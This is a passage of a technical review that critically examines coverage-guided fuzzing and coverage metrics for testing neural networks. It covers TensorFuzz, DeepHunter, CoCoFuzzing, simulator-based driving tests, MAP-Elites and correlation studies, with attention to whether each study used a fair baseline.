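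|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 871 / 776 | 69.4% / 70.6% | 237.9 / 283.3 |
| 2 | 789 / 680 | 66.7% / 67.8% | 194.6 / 253.2 |
| 3 | 734 / 658 | 68.9% / 70.2% | 170.8 / 182.7 |

The coverage term reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14%. Pei and colleagues accept this loss because they think the remaining failures are more diverse, with fewer repeats of the same root cause. But they measure diversity by adding up the pixel changes between each generated image and its own seed, so a set of heavily changed images would score as diverse even if they all failed for the same reason. In these experiments the tool could only lighten or darken the whole image, so a higher score mostly means a stronger change in brightness. Counting the different pairs of digits the networks confused would have come closer to counting different failures.

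Raising λ₂, the weight on coverage, from 0.5 to 3 also delayed the first disagreement. The average time increased from 0.19 to 0.26 seconds for the digit classifiers and from 0.09 to 0.25 seconds for networks that detect malicious PDF files. The search also took longer for the other three groups of networks. DeepXplore already had a direct signal of how close it was to a failure, and coverage competed with it.

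### TensorFuzz

TensorFuzz has no such signal. It mutates stored inputs at random and keeps a mutant if its activations are far enough from all the stored ones. Odena and Goodfellow compared it with random search on three targets:

| Target | Oracle | TensorFuzz | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier with an unsafe loss function | Any non-finite value | Found one in all 10 runs | Found none in 10 trials of 100,000 samples |
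| Digit classifier and its 16-bit copy | Different predictions | Found disagreements for 70% of the seeds tried | Found none with the same number of mutations |
| Small character-level language model | Any of ten banned words | Produced six of the words in 24 hours | Produced one in 24 hours |

For their first target, Odena and Goodfellow deliberately used a badly implemented cross-entropy loss, a function that scores predictions during training. Cross-entropy takes the logarithm of a probability, and a naive version fails when the probability is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, this can happen when one class's logit is about 104 below the highest. The trained classifier had 98% accuracy on validation data, and no image in MNIST caused a numerical error. Random search tried a million samples in total without finding an error, which suggests that its chance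 of success per sample was below about three in a million.

The 32-bit classifier and its 16-bit copy agreed on all 10,000 test images. The fuzzer could change each pixel by at most 0.4 from its value in the seed, to keep the digits recognisable. It still found disagreements for most seeds. The two probably disagree when the classifier's two highest scores are almost equal, since rounding to 16 bits changes the scores only slightly.

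The language model reads a prompt and continues it one character at a time. Each mutation adds, deletes or replaces one character of the prompt. Odena and Goodfellow reset the random number generator before every continuation, so the same prompt always produced the same text. Both methods also got the model to repeat words. Odena and Goodfellow ran each method only once, so luck may explain part of the difference in banned words.

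### What a fair baseline has to do

Odena and Goodfellow present the random search baseline in their first experiment as evidence that coverage guidance is necessary for efficiency. However, TensorFuzz differs from a simple random search both in mutating its own mutants and in using coverage to decide which ones to keep. The paper describes the baseline only as random search on samples from the corpus, and doesn't mention it mutating its own mutants. If it always started from the seeds, the experiment cannot separate the effect of coverage guidance from the effect of building on earlier mutants.

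The difference could be large for the language model. With a 20-character seed and a vocabulary of 65 characters, only about 2,600 prompts are one edit away from the seed. A search limited to those prompts would soon repeat them, and repeated prompts would produce the same text. A fuzzer that kept mutants and mutated them again would reach new prompts throughout the 24 hours, whatever its reason for keeping them.

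Keeping mutants at random would not help in the two-character program described earlier, because repeatedly mutating a string is no better than drawing one at random from the 65,536 possibilities. It could help with images, because repeated noise moves an image steadily away from the training data, and that alone may make a network fail.

A fair baseline therefore mutates its own mutants and chooses parents the same way as the guided fuzzer, but ignores coverage when deciding which mutants to keep. If a fuzzer keeps 100,000 mutants in a row and chooses each parent uniformly from the corpus, the last mutant is on average only about 12 mutations from a seed. TensorFuzz instead chooses recent inputs more often, with the probability of choosing input k proportional to e^(t_k), where t_k is the time it added that input. If time advances by one with each addition, TensorFuzz chooses the newest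 input 63% of the time, and the last mutant is about 63,000 mutations from a seed. Without limits on pixel values, the accumulated noise would be 3.5 times that of a single mutation in the first case and 250 times in the second.

The baseline should also keep about as many mutants as the guided fuzzer, chosen at random, because a baseline that keeps every mutant may drift faster than a guided fuzzer that rejects most of them.

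A successful run without such a baseline still shows that fuzzing can find these failures, which may be all that matters to a developer with a broken model. It doesn't show that calculating coverage was worth the extra computation. DeepXplore with λ₂ = 0 is such a baseline, since it keeps changing its own inputs and differs from the full method only in the coverage term, but it follows a gradient instead of mutating at random. Of the three tools that use mutations, only CoCoFuzzing has a baseline that clearly mutates its own mutants.

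### DeepHunter

DeepHunter changes images in ways that should not alter the correct answer. It can adjust contrast, brightness, blur and noise repeatedly, but it can shift, scale, shear or rotate an image only once, because repeating these changes tends to produce invalid images. A changed image, or mutant, counts as an error if the network's prediction for it differs from its prediction for the original seed image. Xie, Ma and colleagues (2019) report that up to 98% of the mutants were valid.

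Xie, Chen and colleagues, in *Coverage-guided Fuzzing for Feedforward Neural Networks*, compared guided and unguided runs on LeNet-4, a small digit classifier. They started from 500 correctly classified test images and ran each version for 2,000 iterations of about 0.24 seconds:

| Coverage criterion | How the fuzzer chooses inputs to mutate | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | Unguided mode | 390 |
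| k-multisection | Prefers inputs it has mutated less often | 1,124 |
| Boundary | Same | 1,743 |
| Strong activation | Same | 1,858 |
| Top-k | Same | 2,032 |
| Neuron coverage | Same | 2,096 |
| Neuron coverage | Uniformly at random | 2,030 |
| Neuron coverage | TensorFuzz's preference for recent inputs | 680 |
| Neuron coverage | DeepTest's preference for recent inputs | 677 |

(DeepTest is an earlier tool for testing driving networks.)

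Guided runs found up to 5.4 times as many errors as the unguided run. But when neuron coverage guided the search, replacing DeepHunter's rule for selecting which input to mutate with TensorFuzz's reduced the number of errors found by two thirds. The choice of selection rule mattered at least as much as the choice of coverage criterion. When k-multisection coverage guided the search, both rules that prefer recent inputs reached less coverage than the unguided run.

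It is also odd that neuron coverage, the coarsest of these criteria, did best. LeNet-4 has 148 neurons by Pei and colleagues' count, and a mutant must activate at least one new neuron to enter the corpus, so neuron coverage could add at most 148 mutants to the 500 seeds. At least 77% of the stored inputs were therefore original seeds, and under uniform selection the fuzzer behaved mostly like an unguided one that mutated only seeds. Yet it found five times as many errors. This might be because the stored mutants were unusually close to failure, but TensorFuzz's selection rule, which picks those mutants most often, led to far fewer errors being found.

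Some other difference between the two modes probably contributed to the fivefold gain, so the gain is only weak evidence that coverage guidance helps find errors. The guided mode may test more mutants in each iteration. Its best run found 2,096 errors in 2,000 iterations, so it must test more than one. Xie and colleagues do not say whether the unguided mode tests as many, or whether it mutates its own mutants.

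Xie and colleagues tested models converted to lower precision, using coverage criteria that reward activations outside the training range. They found four times as many defects as TensorFuzz in MobileNet, an image classifier. The two tools also differ in their mutations and selection rules, so coverage alone may not explain the result.

### CoCoFuzzing

*CoCoFuzzing* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2021) tested three models that take Java methods as input. NeuralCodeSum writes an English summary of a method, while CODE2SEQ and CODE2VEC predict its name. CoCoFuzzing uses ten mutations that leave a method's behaviour unchanged, so the correct answer stays the same. Some rename a variable or add and subtract the same number, and five insert a loop or branch that can never run.

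Wei and colleagues allowed at most three mutations per seed. They cite an earlier finding that about 28% of the code in real projects is unused, and three mutations kept the share of added code below 30% on average. Ten mutations would have raised it to about 60%.

At each step, the guided version tries all ten mutations and keeps the mutant that activates the most new neurons, counting a neuron as active when its scaled output exceeds 0.4. The baseline, Random@3, applies a randomly chosen mutation, then mutates the result twice more in the same way. Wei and colleagues scored the models on the resulting tests, using BLEU for summaries (a measure of how closely the wording matches a reference) and F1 for names (a measure of how many parts of the name are right). Lower scores mean that the tests were more damaging:

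| Model | Original methods | Random@3 | Guided | Best single mutation, applied once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralCodeSum (BLEU) | 40.8 | 8.6 | 6.2 | 6.0 |
| CODE2SEQ (F1) | 71.2 | 63.4 | 55.5 | 58.7 |
| CODE2VEC (F1) | 47.7 | 42.9 | 34.5 | 41.0 |

Guidance beat the baseline on all three models, and this baseline did build on its own mutants. But the last column suggests that much of the gain came simply from inserting unreachable code. The most damaging single mutation was always of this kind, and applying it once did more damage than three random mutations. On NeuralCodeSum, it did slightly more damage than the guided search.

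The guided search chose unreachable-code mutations 71% to 79% of the time, while a random choice among all ten mutations picks one of these five about half the time. The guided search may have done better mainly because inserting a loop or branch activates many new neurons and confuses the models. Comparing it with a random choice among only those five mutations would show whether neuron coverage adds any benefit for individual programs.

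The guided search also used more model runs than Random@3. It runs the model on up to 30 mutants per seed to produce three tests, while Random@3 needs only three mutants. With the same number of runs, a random tester could have generated ten mutants at each step and kept the one with the worst answer, since the correct answer is known.

Wei and colleagues also retrained the models on 10,000 methods and the generated tests. Guided tests improved all three models more than random tests did, with scores of 22.3 against 20.3 for NeuralCodeSum, 25.0 against 23.2 for CODE2SEQ and 15.5 against 15.1 for CODE2VEC. The choice of mutations could explain this advantage too.

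### Failures that suit coverage guidance

Numerical errors suit the method best of the failures in these experiments. Like a crash, a non-finite value is a fault even if the image is meaningless noise, so the fuzzer can move far from its seeds without making the result invalid. Odena and Goodfellow also point out that how close an ordinary number is to "not a number" has no straightforward measure, which leaves a gradient search without an obvious objective.

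Coverage may also help find numerical errors, because a fuzzer that compares logits keeps inputs with unusual logits, and extreme differences between logits can break a naive loss function. Coverage is more useful when the tester doesn't know which operation is unsafe, since a tester who already suspects a particular logarithm can use gradient search to try to minimize its argument.

Odena and Goodfellow planted the numerical fault in their 2018 experiment. In the 2019 version, published with two more co-authors, they also used TensorFuzz to expose broken loss functions in popular GitHub repositories, so the method is not limited to planted faults.

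For the other targets, a search could instead favour inputs that come close to causing a failure. A small gap between a classifier's two highest scores would suggest that an input is close to being misclassified or to getting a different label from a 16-bit copy. For a language model, the search could use the next-character probabilities to find prompts that make a banned word more likely. The experiments with TensorFuzz, DeepHunter and CoCoFuzzing did not include such a search as a baseline.

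## Coverage of a few chosen variables in simulators

A tester can avoid most of the problems with high-dimensional states by measuring coverage over two or three meaningful variables, such as a car's speed, its distance to the nearest obstacle or the curvature of the road. Simulators already record these quantities, and a grid over so few of them stays small, but someone has to choose which variables to use.

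### Crashes around a race track

Sheikhi, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Coverage-Guided Fuzz Testing for Cyber-Physical Systems*, define coverage over continuous states without cutting them into cells. (A cyber-physical system is software that controls something physical, such as a car.) The tester supplies a function P, which reduces the simulator's output y to a few variables, and a range B for those variables. Each failure adds a bell curve of area 1, centred on P(y), with a standard deviation σ that the tester also chooses. The score is the area under the outline of all the curves:

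S = ∫ over B of [max over failures y of N(b; P(y), σ²)] db

In their example, failures at 20 and 60 on a scale from 0 to 100 give a score of 2.0. A third failure at 25 raises the score only to 2.595, because its curve overlaps the one at 20. In one dimension, a second failure at distance d from the first adds 2Φ(d/(2σ)) − 1, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and σ is the standard deviation of each curve. This is 0 for an exact repeat and 0.95 for a failure four standard deviations away.

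Unlike NLC, this score never falls when a test is added, does not depend on the order of the tests, and has a known upper limit. But runs that end safely add nothing to it, so it measures the diversity of failures more than coverage of the states visited.

Their fuzzer, CPSFuzz, uses the score to decide where to mutate. Each input is a sequence of commands that change the cars' speeds, and each round goes as follows:

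1. CPSFuzz picks the stored input it has used least often.
2. It finds the part of the range B with the lowest score and the matching stretch of the input sequence.
3. It inserts, removes or replaces random commands in that stretch only.
4. It runs the mutant and stores it if no car crashes.

Sheikhi and colleagues tested CPSFuzz on the simulator of F1TENTH, a race for small autonomous cars. They measured coverage over a single variable, the percentage of the lap that the car had completed when it crashed, with σ = 1. Each method had five runs of a million time frames, or about 2.8 hours of simulated driving per run. The table gives medians, with crashes calculated from the other columns:

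| Method | Tests | Share that crashed | Crashes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPSFuzz | 361 | 47% | about 171 | 21.1 |
| Random inputs | 499 | 84% | about 421 | 16.3 |
| Hypothesis (generates inputs to break a stated rule) | 562 | 90% | about 503 | 13.5 |
| Atheris (guided by code coverage) | 635 | 44% | about 280 | 3.3 |

CPSFuzz found the fewest crashes, but they covered more of the track. With σ = 1 no curve is higher than 0.4, so the maximum score is about 40. CPSFuzz scored 53% of that maximum and random inputs scored 41%. Atheris did worst, with crashes only in the first 15% of the lap. CPSFuzz also led on an older measure that clusters crashes by location, with six clusters and six isolated crashes. Hypothesis had five clusters and three isolated crashes, random inputs had four clusters, and Atheris had one.

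The comparison doesn't show that the coverage score caused this. A car can crash at 80% of the lap only if it survives the first 80%, and random inputs rarely got past 40%. CPSFuzz starts from runs that finished without a crash and changes one stretch of each, which gets cars further round the track regardless of how it chooses the stretch. Comparing CPSFuzz with a version that picks the stretch at random would isolate the benefit of coverage, but none of the three baselines does this.

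Sheikhi and colleagues report that other values of σ changed the scores but not how the methods compared. That can't hold for every σ, because as σ approaches zero the score becomes a count of distinct crash positions, which would probably favour the methods with the most crashes.

### Measuring coverage of road scenes

Position on a track describes ordinary driving poorly, because most of the danger comes from other road users. *PhysCov* (Hildebrandt, von Stein and Elbaum, 2023) combines sensor readings with the region the vehicle could physically reach, given its speed and dynamics. It approximates the surroundings within that region by a simple geometric shape, and a test adds coverage if it produces a new shape. A parked car too far away to hit does not change the shape.

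In a study of two autonomous vehicles in two simulators, Hildebrandt and colleagues found a high positive correlation between this coverage and the number of crashes. As with test suites for ordinary software, such a correlation is convincing only if the test sets compared are the same size. *SCOUT* (2025) argues that coverage measures of this kind often depend on abstractions specific to one simulator. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) instead describes traffic scenes as graphs, and applies this method to both the CARLA simulator and Argoverse 2.0, a collection of recorded drives.

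Neelofar and Aleti (2023), in *Towards Reliable AI*, kept the number of tests per sample constant. They took 28,964 simulated scenarios for Apollo, Baidu's open driving system, and 5,639 roads for testing lane keeping. For each collection, they selected the features that best predicted failure and projected them onto a plane. They defined coverage as the area the tests occupy divided by the area that feasible tests could occupy. They drew 30 samples of 2,500 tests from each collection and set the share of failing tests in each sample to between 5% and 75%.

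Coverage correlated moderately with the number of failures, but the correlation was not statistically significant in either collection. Only the area occupied by failing tests correlated strongly, but a tester can't compute that area without already knowing which tests fail. Neelofar and Aleti fixed the number of failures in advance, so coverage could increase with it only if failing tests were more spread out than passing ones. The result therefore doesn't rule out that deliberately searching new areas would find more failures.

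The order of events may matter as much as the scene. *Maneuver Sequence Coverage of Scenarios for Autonomous Driving System* (Jin and Rajan, 2026) measures coverage of sequences of driving manoeuvres. Coverage of four-step sequences detected 100% of the violations and threats in a large scenario dataset, compared with 35% for combinations of four manoeuvres in any order and about 30% for an earlier measure called ComOpt. Part of that advantage could come from having more targets. Ten kinds of manoeuvre form 210 unordered sets of four but 5,040 ordered sequences, even without repeats, so covering every sequence is likely to take many more tests.

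A newer kind of simulator makes even the chosen variables unreliable. Some driving simulators now use world models, neural networks that generate the scene as the car moves through it. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WM-Cov*, point out that a request for a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night may produce a daytime scene with only vehicles. They therefore count a requested condition as covered only if it appeared in a plausible run that was neither a duplicate nor an artefact of the generator:

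valid coverage = |requested conditions with valid evidence| / |requested conditions|

In their main experiment, the simulator fully produced what they had asked for in 304 of 360 attempts, so measuring coverage from the requests alone would have overstated it.

### Keeping the test closest to failure in each cell

The measures so far reward a test for being different, and quality-diversity search also rewards it for being close to failure. The method comes from robotics, where researchers use it to find many good ways of doing a task. *Quality with Just Enough Diversity in Evolutionary Policy Search* (2024) traces it to novelty search, which looks only for behaviours unlike those seen before, such as new final positions of a robot in a maze. On hard exploration problems, novelty search can find better solutions than optimising for the task directly. MAP-Elites, introduced by Jean-Baptiste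 Mouret and Jeff Clune, adds competition by dividing the behaviours into a grid and keeping the best solution in each cell, which in testing is the one closest to failure.

Suppose a tester searches for roads on which a car leaves its lane. The grid has two features, and each cell stores the road with the smallest margin between the car and the point at which it counts as out of its lane:

| | Few turns | Many turns |
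|---|---|---|
| Gentle bends | 1.5 m | 1.1 m |
| Sharp bends | 0.6 m | empty |

The search picks a filled cell at random, say the one with many gentle bends, and shifts one point of its road, which makes one bend sharp. The car keeps a margin of 0.9 m on the new road. The new road belongs in the empty cell, so the search stores it, although the 0.6 m road is closer to failure. Later the search mutates the new road and gets another road with many turns and a sharp bend. Its margin is 0.2 m, so it replaces the 0.9 m road. A further mutation brings the margin to −0.1 m, which is a failure.

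A search that always mutated the road closest to failure would have started with the 0.6 m road and might never have tried roads with many turns. A fuzzer guided only by coverage would have stored the 0.9 m road but discarded the 0.2 m road, because the 0.2 m road's cell already held another road.

In *DeepHyperion*, Zohdinasab, Riccio and colleagues (2021) applied MAP-Elites to a digit classifier with 99.8% test accuracy and to a lane-keeping car in the BeamNG driving simulator. They changed the curves that define a digit or a road, which gives more realistic inputs than changing pixels. They measured how close the classifier was to failure by the gap between its confidence in the correct digit and its highest confidence in any other digit.

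Each digit run lasted an hour and each driving run ten hours. The comparison tools were DLFuzz, which changes pixels under the guidance of neuron coverage, and DeepJanus, which looks for pairs of similar inputs where one fails and the other passes. The average numbers of failures were:

| System | DeepHyperion, depending on the features | DeepJanus | DLFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier | 1,163 to 7,292 | 43 | 111 |
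| Lane-keeping car | 140 to 213 | 5.2 | not applicable |

DeepHyperion's failures also occupied more cells, an average of 53 with its best pair of driving features, compared with about five for DeepJanus. These are large differences, but neither competing tool aims to collect as many failures as possible, and there was no random baseline. Some of the digit failures may also be invalid, because the classifier may be right to call an altered five a six. All the seeds were fives, and Zohdinasab and colleagues note that a bold five can pass for a six or a nine when part of the stroke closes into a circle.

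Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, did include random testing. They tested trained agents in three simulated tasks: landing a spacecraft, walking a two-legged robot over obstacles, and driving a taxi around a grid. MAP-Elites kept the test with the lowest total reward in each cell of a 50 × 50 grid. Each method ran 5,000 tests and repeated the experiment ten times. The table compares the number of distinct failing inputs with random testing:

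| Task | MAP-Elites | Novelty search | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bipedal Walker | +30% | +56% | +17% |
| Lunar Lander | up to +206% | up to +152% | about the same |
| Taxi | up to +12% | −23% | −27% |

Novelty search ignores reward, so it is the closest of these methods to a pure coverage search over chosen variables. It beat random testing on two tasks and did worse on the third. Its results on Lunar Lander varied widely between runs. MAP-Elites beat random testing on all three tasks, but it also uses the reward, and a search that only minimised reward, without a grid, might have done as well.

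Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025), in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, come closer to testing this. An earlier tool, INDAGO, trains a small network on the agent's training records to predict failures, then searches for starting conditions that the network predicts will cause one. Bartlett and colleagues added a second goal of making each new test differ from those already selected. Their version found up to 83% more unique failures for a self-driving car and up to 40% more for a parking agent, counting each cluster of similar trajectories as one failure.

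This is good evidence that rewarding difference can help a search that already targets likely failures, though both figures are best cases from eight configurations. The new version also changed the search algorithm, so diversity may not explain the whole gain. The search measured difference over the full list of starting conditions, or a compressed version of it, rather than over a few variables chosen for their meaning.

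### Who chooses the variables

The choice of variables determines which failures the search can tell apart. On the race track, hitting the wall and being rammed by another car count as the same failure if they happen at the same point of the lap. If a grid records only speed and curvature, a test in which low sun blinds the camera adds no coverage when an earlier test has already filled the cell for that speed and curvature.

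The Lunar Lander results show this problem in practice, because how diverse the failures looked depended on what was measured. The grid recorded where the spacecraft first touched the ground and how fast it was falling. By that measure, MAP-Elites found 189% more kinds of failure than random testing, but its failed runs ended in states that were up to 30% closer together. Mazouni and colleagues suggest that the spacecraft first landed in many different places but then slid into the same edge of the landscape.

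Experts can also choose only variables they can measure. Zohdinasab and colleagues had people rate 630 handwritten digits for boldness, smoothness, discontinuity and rotation, then looked for formulas that matched the ratings. Their formula for discontinuity correlated at 0.90 with the human scores, but the best one for smoothness correlated at only 0.05. They dropped smoothness, so a weakness related to it would not have shown up on any of their maps.

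The choice of variables also affects how many failures are found. DeepHyperion found 7,292 failures in the digit classifier when it used rotation and boldness as the two features, but 1,163 with rotation and discontinuity. Mazouni and colleagues tried four pairs of variables on Bipedal Walker. MAP-Elites found between 11.5% and 30% more failing inputs than random testing, depending on the pair. Novelty search, which uses coverage alone, ranged from about 20% fewer than random testing with one pair to 90% more with another, where it was the best method. MAP-Elites also uses the reward, which kept it useful even when the variables were less suitable.

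Coverage can look especially effective when the chosen variables are closely related to the failure. In DeepHyperion's driving experiment, the pair of variables with the most failing cells included the car's average distance from the centre of its lane. The failure was leaving the lane, so filling the cells for large distances pushed the car towards failing. This helps find failures, but it means that filling the grid is partly a search for near misses.

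As in partition testing, giving every category the same number of tests helps only if failures are concentrated in rare categories. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) makes this point by comparing equal division with sampling in proportion to real driving. If there are ten scenario types and only one has failures, dividing 100 tests equally gives that type ten tests. Sampling in proportion to driving gives it one test if it makes up 1% of driving and 60 if it makes up 60%.

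The main reply to the objection is that other people can inspect the choice. A safety engineer can see that a grid leaves out rain and ask for it, but would struggle to judge whether 0.75 is the right threshold for a neuron. Testers can also take the variables from a written requirement. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, a testing vendor's account of a United Nations regulation on automated driving, lists what a developer needs, including defined coverage metrics and targets, and a documented choice of scenarios tied to the conditions in which the vehicle is meant to operate. Woodlief's *Bridging the Semantic Gap between Autonomous Vehicle Requirements and Complex Sensor Data* uses scene graphs to connect sensor data to written requirements about how objects relate to each other, such as keeping a distance from a cyclist ahead.

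A requirement lists the conditions a system must handle, but a trained policy may fail because of something nobody listed. Testers can partly check for this by describing the failures again with variables the search did not use, as Mazouni and colleagues did with the final states.

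## Correlation between coverage and failures in image classifiers

Image classifiers run in milliseconds, and standard datasets contain thousands of labelled photographs, so researchers can compare hundreds of test sets and check whether those with higher coverage contain more failures. Most studies of neuron-based criteria have found a weak correlation or none. A few have found a strong one, but these often measured something other than the link between coverage and failures.

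### Comparing test sets of equal size

The basic experiment has four steps:

1. Draw many test sets of the same size at random from a pool of labelled images.
2. Measure the coverage of each set.
3. Count the failures in each set.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between coverage and failures.

Suppose a classifier gets 10% of images wrong, and a researcher tests it on 50 sets of 100 images and 50 sets of 1,000. The small sets contain about 10 failures each and the large ones about 100. The large sets also have higher coverage, unless the coverage criterion has already saturated. Even if coverage and the number of failures were unrelated among sets of the same size, Spearman's rank correlation between them (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones) would be 0.75 across all 100 sets.

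When test sets are all the same size, the correlation between coverage and failures depends on which images they contain. If coverage were the sum of a separate contribution from each image, the correlation across random sets would equal the correlation across single images between an image's contribution and whether the network misclassifies it. Real criteria are not additive, because a second image that activates the same neurons adds no coverage, but the correlation still roughly reflects whether misclassified images reach more new states than correctly classified ones. If a criterion is saturated, every set gets the same score, so the experiment cannot show whether coverage and failures are related.

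In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), Li, Ma and colleagues compared equal-sized sets of ordinary images with different misclassification rates. They found no correlation between a set's coverage and the number of misclassified images in it.

### Random sets and clusters of errors

Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) report the most detailed experiment of this kind in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*. They tested six classifiers: two for handwritten digits, two for the small photographs of CIFAR-10, one for clothing and one for house numbers. For each classifier, they drew 60 random test sets at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images. They calculated a separate correlation for each of the 30 combinations of classifier and size.

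They counted clusters of similar errors, because one weakness can cause many misclassifications. For each misclassified image, they took 512 features from VGG-16, a network trained on ImageNet, and added the true and predicted classes. They compressed these lists, grouped images that lay close together, and dropped images that fitted no group. They treated each cluster as one fault, which gave between 85 and 187 faults per classifier.

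To check that clusters behave like faults, they retrained two of the classifiers on 85% of the images in a cluster and tested them on the rest, repeating this for each of the ten largest clusters. On average, the retrained classifiers got 67% and 69% of the held-out images right, compared with 28% and 30% of images from other clusters. Images in the same cluster therefore tend to share a fault, but the clusters are not cleanly separated.

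Aghababaeyan and colleagues compared seven coverage criteria with two measures of how varied the images are. The more successful one, geometric diversity, also uses VGG-16 features. If V is a table with one row of features per image, then

GD = det(V Vᵀ)

which is the squared volume of the shape that the rows span. Two images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) score 1. Two similar images with features (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1) score 0.01, and two identical images score 0. The calculation never runs the network under test.

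| Measure | Settings with a significant positive correlation, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 30 |
| Standard deviation of features | 10 |
| k-multisection coverage | 5 |
| Top-k coverage | 4 |
| Likelihood-based surprise coverage | 3 |
| Neuron coverage | 2 |
| Boundary coverage | 2 |
| Strong activation coverage | 2 |
| Distance-based surprise coverage | 0 |

Coverage correlated significantly with faults in 18 of 210 cases, compared with about five expected by chance if no criterion were related to faults. Counting only significant results misses weak correlations, because with 60 test sets a correlation has to reach about 0.25 to be significant. A true correlation of 0.15 would reach that threshold in only about one case in five. The published coefficients for four of the classifiers average about 0.17 for top-k coverage, 0.09 for neuron coverage and 0.03 for distance-based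 surprise, so top-k coverage is probably weakly correlated with faults.

The same average for geometric diversity is 0.31, which is higher but still modest. This result calls for caution because the diversity score and the fault count both rely on VGG-16. A set whose images are spread out in VGG-16's features will tend to have errors spread over more clusters, whatever network is under test. Aghababaeyan and colleagues checked that the number of clusters of all images in a set does not correlate positively with its number of faults. This makes the problem less likely, but the check does not involve the diversity score itself.

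The coefficients for diversity are also surprisingly uniform. All 20 lie between 0.25 and 0.39, with a standard deviation of 0.04. Each is calculated from only 60 test sets, so chance alone should produce a standard deviation of about 0.12, close to the 0.14 observed for neuron coverage. Another group should repeat the experiment before testers rely on the result.

Counting clusters instead of individual errors changed the result. In preliminary experiments, whose figures they did not publish, Aghababaeyan and colleagues found no significant correlation between the plain misclassification rate and either coverage or diversity. For small test sets, this is hard to reconcile with the main result. One of the digit classifiers gets 12% of images wrong, so a set of 100 contains about 12 errors. If its 85 clusters were equally large, these errors would fall into about 11 clusters, and the two counts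 would be almost the same. The counts would differ much only in larger sets, where the 122 errors in 1,000 images would fall into about 65 clusters. Very uneven cluster sizes could explain why the results differ for small sets.

Those digit classifiers also had unusually low accuracies of 84.5% and 88%, whereas similar networks in other studies exceed 98%. Well-trained networks make fewer errors, and probably different kinds of errors, so the correlations might be different for them.

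### Comparing networks instead of test sets

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, compared different networks on the same test set. They trained 25 networks on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10, then attacked each with three methods that compute small, misleading changes to an image. They retrained each network separately on the altered images from each attack, which produced 75 more networks. The study took more than 6,100 hours of GPU time, much of it for computing coverage.

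They compared coverage with robustness, meaning a network's resistance to small changes in its input. Their main measure of robustness, the CLEVER score, estimates how much an image must be altered before the network's answer can change. Neuron coverage had a Kendall correlation between −0.16 and −0.29 with the CLEVER scores, so networks in which the test images activated more neurons tended to be slightly less robust. On CIFAR-10, strong activation coverage had a weak positive correlation with robustness. No coverage criterion correlated positively with robustness on handwritten digits.

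This result about networks is sound, but it provides little evidence about test sets. The equivalent study of ordinary software would run one test suite on 100 programs and check whether the programs with more lines executed had fewer bugs. A strong relation would be unlikely, because the programs differ in so many other ways. Architecture mattered in this study, since networks in the GoogLeNet family often showed correlations opposite to those of the other networks.

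Dong and colleagues also found that most of the criteria correlate with one another, but boundary coverage and strong activation coverage correlate mainly with each other. Agreement among five criteria is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because they partly measure the same thing.

### Raising coverage on purpose

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, changed coverage deliberately rather than relying on chance differences between random sets of inputs. They modified projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that changes an image in small steps towards a wrong answer while limiting the total change. They added a term that rewards the attack for activating more neurons.

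According to *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022), adding the coverage term made the attack worse at producing misclassified images. Higher neuron coverage was also associated with less natural images and predictions concentrated in fewer classes. DeepXplore's coverage term also reduced the number of failures. In both cases, the gradient already pointed towards failure, and the coverage term competed with it.

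### Retraining on tests that add coverage

The usual way to repair a classifier is to add failing images to the training data and retrain it. If coverage identifies the more valuable tests, retraining on them should produce a better classifier.

Dong and colleagues compared how much the attack images raised coverage with how much robustness improved after retraining. They found no correlation, except a negative one for top-k coverage on CIFAR-10. In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) built up their training data in stages. At each stage, they transformed images with DeepHunter and added those that the network misclassified and that increased coverage. They then retrained the original network on the dataset from each stage.

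Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment, adding satellite images and a larger network. In both studies, none of the measures of quality improved steadily as coverage rose. These measures include the share of attack images that a network gets wrong and its confidence in the wrong answers. But a real upward trend with some noise would also fail to show steady improvement. Adding images in stages also changes both the coverage and the amount of training data.

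Yang and colleagues therefore added a more direct comparison, in which each round instead tested the latest retrained network, as a developer would. One version added only misclassified images that raised coverage, and the other added only misclassified images that did not. They found no significant difference between the resulting networks on any of eleven measures of quality, with p-values from 0.079 to 0.487 against a significance threshold of 0.05. The lowest values are compatible with a small benefit that a larger experiment might detect, but a large benefit would probably have shown up.

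The two groups also compared DeepHunter with gradient attacks. Yan and colleagues found that PGD caused more misclassifications, and Yang and colleagues confirmed this with PGD and a one-step attack that needs less computation (p < 0.001). This shows that a tester with access to gradients should use them. Neither comparison includes DeepHunter with its coverage check switched off, so they don't show whether coverage helps a fuzzer without gradients.

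Researchers disagree about why retraining on gradient attacks fails to protect a network against DeepHunter's images, and sometimes makes it more vulnerable to them. Yan and colleagues' explanation was that gradient attacks only adjust pixel values, whereas DeepHunter can also rotate, shift or blur the image. If that were the whole explanation, retraining on gradient attacks should protect against a version of DeepHunter limited to changing pixel values.

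Yang and colleagues built that version of the fuzzer, which can only change contrast, brightness and individual pixels or add noise. They also built one that can only rotate, shift, scale, shear or blur images. Retraining on gradient attacks protected classifiers no better against the first version than against the second. They conclude that gradient attacks and coverage-guided fuzzing find different defects even when they make similar changes. The size and pattern of the changes could also matter. On CIFAR-10, the gradient attacks could change a pixel by at most 16 of its 255 levels, but a change in brightness shifts all the pixels together and may exceed that limit.

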